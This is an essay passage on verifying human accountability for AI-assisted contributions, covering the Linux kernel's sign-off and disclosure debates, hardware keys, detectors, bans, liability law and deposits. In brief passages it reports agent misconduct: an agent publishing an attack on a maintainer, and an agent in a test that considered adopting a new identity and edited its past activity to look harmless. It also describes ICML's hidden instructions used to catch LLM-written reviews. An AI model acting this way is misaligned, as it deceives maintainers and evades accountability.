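The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". By signing off on an AI-assisted kernel patch, the sender therefore claims to have reviewed the code and accepted responsibility for it, and maintainers can hold a false claim against them.

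A sign-off is still weak evidence that anyone read the code. It is ordinary text that Git adds when the command includes *-s*, and an agent that can run Git can include that option too. The document includes instructions written for AI assistants, which must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, admit what they could not test, and never send anything themselves. An agent that has read these rules may well follow them, but if its operator has told it to ignore them, the sign-off will look the same.

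### Why the kernel stopped asking for a label

For part of 2026, the kernel project also asked contributors to label AI-assisted patches. Maintainers had agreed at their 2025 summit that people must be accountable for patches and should disclose the tools they use, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rule first called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version. Brauner (2026), in a patch called *coding-assistants*, objected that this gave AI companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. From July the line was just "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model).

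On 8 October, the maintainers' summit in Prague agreed to drop the label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives the figures behind the decision. Of a record 18,533 changes in one development cycle, 1,884, or about 10%, had the label. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models.

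If Airlie's guess also holds for patches, a reviewer could have learned almost nothing from a missing label. About 16,680 of the changes would have involved AI, and about 14,800 of those would have had no label. So 89% of the unlabelled changes would have been AI-assisted, compared with 90% of all changes.

Some contributors had never heard of the rule, while others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Vlastimil Babka, quoted by Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), thought the rule couldn't be enforced because people could deny using AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended the label in July on the Linux Kernel Mailing List. He found it useful for deciding how to review a patch, and thought anyone who lied about it was responsible for the lie. By October he supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure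 Rules* (2026).

Even with an honest label, reviewers would not have known whether anyone had read the patch. One participant in the Linux Kernel Mailing List discussion asked whether the label was meant for patches that a model had written in one attempt, model-written patches that the sender had then carefully reviewed, or both. These two kinds of patch need very different amounts of checking.

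The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to be open about where their content came from, to understand their entire submission and to be ready to respond to reviewers. The summit suggested describing the use of AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when someone later finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether a model wrote the faulty code. That is a loss for anyone studying how AI affects the kernel's quality, but it matters less for accountability, because the name in the sign-off stays with the change.

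### Disclosure or ownership

Other projects ban AI-generated contributions, and Open Source Says No quotes their policies. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, decline anything they believe includes or derives from AI output. The maintainer of stb, a collection of small code libraries, won't even take bug reports that an AI has reviewed. Both bans rely on senders to be honest about using AI or on maintainers to guess correctly.

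A template policy, AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), bans contributors from disclosing AI use. Projects that adopt it do not ask what tools contributors use on their own machines, and may automatically close a submission that mentions AI. Contributors must have tested the work, be able to explain every line, and answer reviewers in their own words. The policy is not entirely consistent, since contributors must also affirm that they wrote everything themselves. Maintainers may close a submission on suspicion, without proof or an explanation, and the policy includes an advance apology to people whose good work they close by mistake.

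De Icaza's experience shows why a project might prefer not to ask. He offered Godot a small bug fix that his team had already tested in production, and told the project how he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules, but a contributor who hid the AI use might well have got the same fix merged. De Icaza says the fix was one of 60 to 80 improvements his team has made to its own copy of Godot, and that teams like his will keep such fixes to themselves if submitting them is too much trouble. This is only his account, and Godot has good reasons to protect its reviewers.

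A disclosure rule works only if honest answers don't get people into trouble, and maintainers can't reliably find out whether someone used AI just by asking. An ownership rule also starts with the sender's word, but a maintainer can test whether contributors understand their code by asking a few questions about it. When a developer argued that the kernel still needed to set expectations about AI, Linus Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers too, and said that what matters is whether people understand what they submit.

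### A touch at the moment of submission

A digital signature is better evidence than a sign-off, but if the secret key is a file on the contributor's laptop, an agent running there may be able to use it repeatedly without the contributor's knowledge. A *hardware security key*, a small device that plugs into the laptop, can prevent this. The secret key never leaves the device, which can be set to sign only when somebody touches it. Some models have a fingerprint reader and respond only to fingerprints the owner has registered.

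Suppose Amina, the student who wants to fix how Ghostty displays Arabic, has an agent write the code. When the agent asks Git to sign the change, her device signs only after someone touches it. If the project's maintainers know that her key requires a touch, the signature is good evidence that somebody was at the device when it signed the change.

The project still doesn't know what Amina thought she was approving. Most of these devices have no screen, so an attacker who controlled her laptop could show her one change and have the device sign another. A screen would help only a little, because it would show the change's fingerprint, a string of characters that means nothing to a reader. She might also touch the device without looking at the code.

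Requiring a touch for each approval would have helped at Bashi AI, where Manji could not establish which approvals under his account had been his own decisions. The agents could not have approved anything while he was away, and each approval would have shown that somebody was present. But the requirement would have defeated the purpose of the arrangement, which was to let agents approve changes without waiting for him.

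Touch confirmation adds almost no work or expense for the institution once its software can check for it. But at five seconds per touch, one deceiver could confirm 1,000 submissions in 83 minutes. So the method works well against an agent that acts without its principal's knowledge and poorly against a principal who wants to flood a project. It also excludes contributors who can't afford a device or get one delivered.

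### Records of the work

Another approach is to ask for evidence of how somebody did the work. A word processor can save a history of every keystroke. When a person drafts an article from scratch, the history usually shows pauses, deletions and moved paragraphs, whereas pasted text appears all at once. A screen recording shows more, including the sources the writer opened and the tests a programmer ran.

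These records are easy to fake. A writer can read a chatbot's article off a second screen and type it in by hand, which produces a genuine keystroke history. A simple program can type the same article with pauses and mistakes. An agent that operates a computer through its screen leaves a real recording just by doing the task. The records have been useful so far partly because few people had any reason to fake them. MJ Rathbun's round-the-clock activity revealed that it was an agent, but its operator could easily have limited it to working hours. If a large journal started requiring such records, paper mills would probably sell convincing ones within months.

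Records are better evidence that someone did not read the work than that they did. At 250 words a minute, a 6,000-word manuscript takes 24 minutes to read. If the log shows that an author had the final version open for 40 seconds before approving it, she almost certainly did not read it there, though she may have read a printed copy. A log showing the document open for half an hour does not establish that she read it, because she could have left it open while doing something else.

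Evidence is harder to fake when someone else holds it. A laboratory instrument, for example, may store its log on a server where the author cannot edit it. Most small code changes leave no such record, because the contributor does everything on one computer.

A screen recording may also contain passwords, private messages or an employer's confidential code, so many honest people would refuse to share one. Reviewers would not have time to watch six hours of video for a forty-line change, so they would need software to check it. A dishonest submitter would then only have to get past that software.

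### Live questions

A live conversation tests understanding more directly. Suppose the maintainer of the spreadsheet library calls Marta Kowalczyk about her fix. He asks how she noticed the bug and what her code does with a date that has no year. Then he changes one line and asks her which test will fail. Someone who has worked through the code can usually answer within a few seconds or explain what they would need to look up.

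Good answers show that the person on the call understands the change now, but not that she read it before sending it, since she could have studied it that morning. An honest author may also answer badly because she has forgotten the details of something she wrote six months ago. Present understanding may be enough for a maintainer, who mainly wants somebody who can fix the code if it breaks. A journal investigating made-up data has more reason to care what the author knew when she submitted the paper.

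Questioning people about their submissions on a call takes a lot of time. If arranging the call takes five minutes, preparing questions ten and talking fifteen, each submission takes half an hour. Twenty submissions would use up all ten hours that a volunteer maintainer might have in a week, before any ordinary review. Universities question doctoral students in person, which can take several experts an afternoon, but a thesis represents years of work, and few projects could justify anything similar for a forty-line fix.

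Written questions take less effort than live calls, and maintainers already use them, but a contributor can paste them into a chatbot. Live calls are losing some of their advantage too, because software can transcribe the question as the maintainer speaks, send it to a model along with the code, and display an answer within seconds. A pause of a few seconds doesn't show that the caller is doing this, since honest people pause too. The maintainer can ask the caller to share her screen, but she can read from a phone beside it. He can ask faster follow-up questions, but these are hard on people who stammer, get nervous or are speaking their third language.

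Undark's phone call worked because the woman on the line had no help and did not know her own pitch. A call is still a good way to catch people who have not prepared, probably including many who send work they have not read. It is much weaker against a well-equipped deceiver, who may soon be able to have an agent with a synthetic face and voice take the call. Meeting in person would prevent most of this but would exclude nearly everyone who can't travel.

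### What AI-text detectors measure

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The best are now quite accurate on ordinary prose. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 working paper. Pangram, the program that analysed the false Caroline Williams's pitch, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, while an open-source detector frequently labelled human writing as AI-generated. So an accusation based on a detector's result means little unless the accuser names the detector.

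Wrongly flagging even 0.5% of 10,000 human-written manuscripts would put 50 honest authors under suspicion. Results for essays and news articles may not apply to code, where a short fix can look much the same whoever wrote it.

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether the named person read and approved the work. De Icaza says he had an AI tool fix the English in his post about SwiftTerm because he is Mexican and makes a lot of typos. A detector might flag the post, but he published it under his own name and clearly stands behind it. If a paper mill paid a human ghostwriter, the manuscript would pass the detector even if the named author had never read it.

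An AI-text detector can help an editor decide which submissions to examine more closely, especially if the publication bans AI text for its own sake. But its result gives the editor very little reason to reject work that the author can explain and defend.

### How closely people look at what they approve

Most of these checks assume that people who approve something have looked at it. Coding agents provide a large natural test of this assumption, because many ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company was introducing a mode that handles many of the decisions automatically, and argued that people stop paying close attention when they must approve so many.

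The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of the requests if 93% were reasonable. To measure attention, somebody has to include requests that should be refused and count how many users approve.

In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's suggestion *automation bias*.

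The radiologists were examining the images, so the experiment shows that a person can look at a piece of work and still adopt the machine's judgement of it. Reading a patch is different from classifying an X-ray, and a programmer can run the code to check it. But a contributor who reads an agent's confident explanation before reading its code may be less likely to notice a mistake. Reading the code first would probably help.

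Approvers also get little practice at refusing. If one request in 500 is harmful, somebody who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time and may go months without seeing a reason to change. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A company could likewise add faulty changes to its review queue, provided nobody can merge them by accident. The share its reviewers caught, say six out of ten, would roughly indicate how reliable their approval is.

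Open-source projects would need their maintainers' consent to try this. In 2021 Linux kernel maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent deliberately flawed patches as an experiment. Volunteers who already have too much to review are unlikely to welcome deliberate faults.

A rule that requires a human in the loop should therefore state what the human must do. "A person must approve every change" allows somebody to approve fifty in a minute. Matplotlib's requirement that the person can demonstrate understanding is better, because a maintainer can test it. A project could also ask its members for one approval of the finished change instead of dozens along the way, and have the approver write a sentence about what they checked. An agent could write that sentence too, so requiring it would mainly help people who intend to review the change properly.

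Reviewers also need enough time. Bashi AI merged roughly 20 changes a day in the period Manji audited. Careful review at fifteen minutes per change would have taken a reviewer about five hours a day. If a company requires human approval without setting aside that time, it will probably still get approvals, but they wouldn't be good evidence that anyone had read the code.

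## What can be done to the named person when the work is bad?

Suppose the maintainer of the spreadsheet library has established that Marta Kowalczyk exists, that she sent the forty-line fix and that she read it. Six months later he discovers that the fix changes dates in some users' files. If she made an honest mistake, he mainly wants her help repairing it. If she did it on purpose, or keeps sending work this bad, he needs a way to stop her or hold her responsible for the harm. His checks are useful only if they help him do one of these things.

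| Consequence | What the institution must know | How a new identity escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Nothing about the sender | The sender doesn't need one |
| Ban | An account, key or personhood tag that the sender would use again | Easily, unless accounts are hard to get |
| Shared list | An identifier that every member of the scheme sees | Easily, if the list holds only names and email addresses |
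| Retraction | Which work came from the sender | An invented name has no reputation to lose |
| Withheld payment | That the work is bad, before the money leaves | It doesn't bring back the lost fee |
| Legal action | A legal name, an address and a court with power over the person | Until somebody traces the person behind it |

### Bans and the price of a new name

A sender whose work is rejected loses only the effort of producing it, which agents have made very small. A banned sender also needs a new identity to submit again. If a deceiver can get a false identity accepted for $20, a ban amounts to a $20 fine. Someone with an established account, such as nightjar7, loses far more, so bans do the most harm when they hit such contributors by mistake.

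An agent may think of changing its name without any help. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, during the AI Security Institute's test in July the agent considered adopting a new identity after a human reviewer challenged its pull request, and edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. Nesbitt (2026), in a satirical internet standard for non-human contributors, proposes treating agents as one contributor if they differ only in account name, picture or instructions. The rule is sensible, but a maintainer can apply it only after finding out who runs the agents. Nesbitt concedes that his standard constrains "precisely the set of contributors who did not need constraining".

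arXiv's bans are harder to escape because a new account there generally needs an endorsement. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly had not checked a model's output. Besides invented references, the evidence can include remarks the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page. After the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before arXiv would take it, Times Higher Education reported. By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing something milder. He told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv makes this demand in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically drops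 it after three such papers.

arXiv's rule that all co-authors answer for a paper gives them a reason to read it, but the rule doesn't apply to people who never agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson calls adding somebody without their knowledge major misconduct and says arXiv would generally refer it to the relevant academic institutions. That could end a professor's career, but an operator with no employer has little to fear from it.

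The ban also depends on somebody noticing the bad paper. One study found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that judging each case and answering appeals could take a lot of work, and that selective enforcement would leave authors little reason to stop. If arXiv caught one bad paper in 20, an author who posted two bad papers a month would be caught after ten months on average.

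The International Conference on Machine Learning can penalize reviewers by rejecting papers, since many of its reviewers have their own under consideration. In March 2026 it rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had used language models after agreeing not to. The conference detected this by hiding instructions in the papers it sent out, which led models to put particular phrases in the reviews. The reviewers could have opened new accounts, but their papers would still have been rejected. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their papers.

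### Lists that institutions share

A ban applies in more places if institutions share it. IEEE, the engineering society, keeps a list of prohibited authors for its journals and conferences to check. Vouch similarly lets software projects share denouncements. These lists work best against people who have to keep using their own names, such as a paper mill's customer who needs publications for a promotion.

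Names are poor identifiers, however. If one in a thousand honest arXiv submissions came from someone who shared a name with a person on such a list, the list would have flagged about 40 of them in September 2026. Adding an ORCID number would prevent most of these mistakes, but a banned author can easily register a new one.

British banks have more experience with this problem. They share records of suspected fraud through Cifas, a non-profit organisation. A record can stay there for six years, and people can ask to see their records and challenge them. Victims of identity theft can also register with Cifas, so that member companies make extra checks when someone applies in their name. Magazines could copy the victims' register at little cost. With a shared list of impersonated journalists, editors would have known to telephone Caroline Williams without accusing anyone.

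### Taking back the work or the money

Retraction warns readers and damages the author's reputation. The penalty can be severe for a real researcher who bought a place on a paper, but it has no effect on an invented one. Retraction also doesn't remove the work completely. arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent record, so it may withdraw a bad one or add a comment but normally won't delete it. A software project can undo a change in a minute, but copies of the faulty version may stay on users' computers for years.

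An institution can withhold payment even if it doesn't know who the sender is, but only if it discovers the problem before it pays. Science took 89 days to remove the false Williams's story, so paying 60 days after publication would still have paid the impostor. A 90-day rule would have saved the fee, but every honest freelancer would have waited three months for theirs. A publication could instead delay only a new writer's first payment, though this would put the burden on beginners.

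### When nobody can reach the person

Williams emailed the impostor to threaten legal action. According to Cutts, she also reported the identity theft to the UK police, who Williams said opened and closed the case very quickly. English law has no separate offence of identity theft, and the usual charge would be fraud. The publisher that lost the fee is in Washington, the woman whose name the impostor used is in Britain, and the impostor could be anywhere, which may be why the police spent little time on the case.

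American courts also let a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask a judge to order a platform to hand over the account's records. Judges often want evidence of a real claim first, because critics and whistleblowers also rely on anonymity. Scott Shambaugh could perhaps have tried this against MJ Rathbun's operator. Legal fees would probably have run to thousands of dollars, and the records might have led only to a throwaway email address.

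If the records lead abroad, the plaintiff usually needs a foreign court's help to collect any money. For an $800 article, nobody would bother.

Governments have far greater powers but face the same obstacle with North Korea's remote workers. On 28 October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned six of them who had earned at least $750,000 since 2025, along with managers and two Russians whom it accuses of laundering money (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). The sanctions freeze any property these people have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them, but don't bring anyone before a judge.

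Most of the people American courts have convicted are helpers who lent their names or hosted laptops, including at least one serving soldier. These convictions still do some good, because someone who might go to prison will want more than $500 a month to lend their name. But the FBI says the scheme's recruiters now look for Americans in financial difficulty and offer them small jobs, such as hosting a laptop or sitting an interview for someone else. Some of them may not understand what they are joining, so fear of prosecution won't deter them.

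### Who answers for an agent in law?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under that approach, an unexpected malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as a malfunction in any other tool.

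American law on electronic contracts is similar. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, and New York has its own statute. Under the model law, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So if Daniel Reyes sets up an agent to find him work and it accepts a $2,000 job while he is asleep, he probably has to do the job or be liable for breaking the contract. The client doesn't need to show that Reyes read the offer.

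Platform terms such as GitHub's also make account holders responsible for what agents do under their accounts. Lowenstein Sandler says breach of such terms may be the most immediate legal claim when an agent misbehaves. But the contract is between the user and the platform, so usually only the platform can enforce it, normally by suspending the account.

An open-source maintainer has even less recourse. Most contributors sign no contract with the project beyond its licence, and common licences provide the code "as is", without warranty. Marta would therefore almost certainly owe nothing for an honest mistake. If she had hidden a backdoor in her fix, prosecutors could charge her under computer crime laws.

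In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer named Peter LoDuca signed a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. He had not checked them. His colleague Steven Schwartz had done the research, but LoDuca signed because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He could do so because a lawyer's signature on a federal filing certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, and because the court knew where to find them. A sign-off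 on a pull request usually doesn't certify that the signer has made such an inquiry, and the project's maintainers usually don't know where to find the signer.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The law is less settled when an agent does something its principal never wanted. For contracts, one approach is to ask what the people behind the program knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Singapore's highest court examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found no reason to think he meant to exploit such a mistake, and ruled against the exchange. The court relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always did what it was programmed to do. Its reasoning fits an agent built on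 a language model less well, because the person who set up the agent may not know what it will do.

American courts usually decide liability for harm to a stranger by asking whether the defendant was careless. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had told it to answer comments without asking first, which a judge might well consider careless. A more cautious operator could set clear limits and watch the logs, and the agent might still defame somebody overnight. If the operator took reasonable care, the victim might have no claim against anyone.

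Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If Marta's agent were asked only to fix a bug but published an attack on the maintainer, the maintainer could have a claim against the company that made the model. Three members of the US House of Representatives released the discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is not law and has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

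Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product-liability claims, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that several senators from both parties argued in September that users as well as makers of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability.

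The best argument for making developers pay is that they can do most to prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, makes this case in a model bill for US states, arguing that only the developer has access to the training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. It adds that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto the businesses that buy their models. Developers are also much easier to find than operators. The companies whose models MJ Rathbun used have offices and lawyers, but Shambaugh never learned who ran it.

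However, a victim would have to know which company to sue, and MJ Rathbun's attack was not labeled to show which of the agent's several models wrote it. If the operator had used a model with freely downloadable weights, its developer might have been abroad, or somebody else might have altered the model since its release. The operator's logs would probably identify the model, but the victim would first have to find the operator.

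Developers could also object that they don't control how people use their models. Most of the unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's test came from an Anthropic model, but the institute had switched off some of the safeguards, so it seems unfair for Anthropic to bear the whole cost. And if developers always paid, operators would have less reason to supervise their agents, and some would claim that an attack they had ordered was unintended. A court could divide the damages according to what each party controlled, but it would need records of the instructions, the model and the safeguards in use.

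The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would instead have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published details of how their models work. Doctors and lawyers who used AI without checking its output would have remained liable to their clients, according to VentureBeat. This might work in a hospital, where the patient knows the doctor's name, but it would have done little for Shambaugh, who was not anyone's client.

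### Deposits instead of names

An institution can also require the sender to pay a deposit with each submission, and refund it unless a reviewer judges the work bad. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed this for email in 2004. Strangers would post a small bond, which the recipient could keep if the message wasted their time.

If the deposit is *d* and the probability that a reviewer judges the work bad is *q*, the sender expects to lose *qd* per submission. With a $20 deposit, an honest newcomer whose work fails a fifth of the time would expect to lose $4 per submission, while a bulk sender whose work fails 95% of the time would expect to lose $19. These failure rates are made up.

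| | Honest newcomer | Bulk sender |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions a month | 1 | 1,000 |
| Probability of a bad verdict (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Expected loss per submission | $4 | $19 |
| Expected loss a month | $4 | $19,000 |
| Monthly cost of a flat $20 fee instead | $20 | $20,000 |

The deposit costs the newcomer a fifth as much as the flat fee would, while the bulk sender loses almost the same amount either way. Sending 1,000 submissions requires $20,000 in deposits whether they come from one name or 500, so new identities don't help the bulk sender and the institution doesn't have to know who anyone is.

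Suppose a submission costs almost nothing to produce and either earns the sender a reward *R* or, with probability *q*, loses the deposit *d*. The average profit per submission is then (1 − *q*)*R* − *qd*, so sending guesses stops being profitable when *d* is more than (1 − *q*)*R*/*q*. For a 1% chance at a $500 bug bounty, that is just over $5. For a paper mill with a 50% chance of selling a paper for $1,000, it is $1,000, which hardly any honest author could afford. A deposit of any size would not have stopped Jia Tan, whose early changes were good, because each deposit would have been returned.

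The penalty depends on what counts as bad work. In November, curl received 45 automated reports, of which five described real vulnerabilities and 36 described ordinary bugs. If each report had required a $20 deposit, refunding only the vulnerabilities would have cost the sender $800. Refunding the useful bug reports too would have reduced this to $80. Reviewers would also need to be fair when they were tired, and a project that kept forfeited deposits would profit from harsh verdicts, which it could avoid by giving the money to charity.

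Sherlock, which runs bug bounties for blockchain software, has required a $250 deposit with each report and returned it if the report was valid. Its users already hold cryptocurrency, so paying is easy. Daniel Stenberg considered a refundable charge for curl in July 2025. He thought it would slow bad reports but seemed hostile for an open project, and he didn't want the trouble of handling money. If payment were by card, a deceiver could use a stolen one, and an honest contributor may not want to reveal the name on theirs.

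The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged $100 per paper for its 2026 meeting and spent the money on supporting reviewers. A paper was free if none of its authors were named on another submission. The exemption protects a student with one paper, but it also rewards somebody who splits their work among invented authors, so the conference still has to check names.

A $100 fee is also much harder to afford in some countries than in others. In 2023 India's government raised its standard stipend for new doctoral researchers to 37,000 rupees a month, or roughly $400, so one fee would take about a quarter of a month's income. Even a refundable $20 could be too much for a student with no spare money or no card that works abroad. Critics have raised similar objections to publication fees for years. AmeliCA, a Latin American alliance of universities and journals, has opposed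 charging authors since its launch in 2018. Publishers often waive these fees for authors in the poorest countries, but authors in India and Brazil usually don't qualify.

An institution could set a lower deposit for people in poorer countries, but a bulk sender would claim to live in one of them. The institution could also let an existing member vouch for a newcomer who can't pay, or allow everyone one submission at a time without a deposit. The free submission would help beginners most, because they wouldn't have to know anybody. But a bulk sender could claim one for every name they used, so the institution would again need to know whether two newcomers were the same person.
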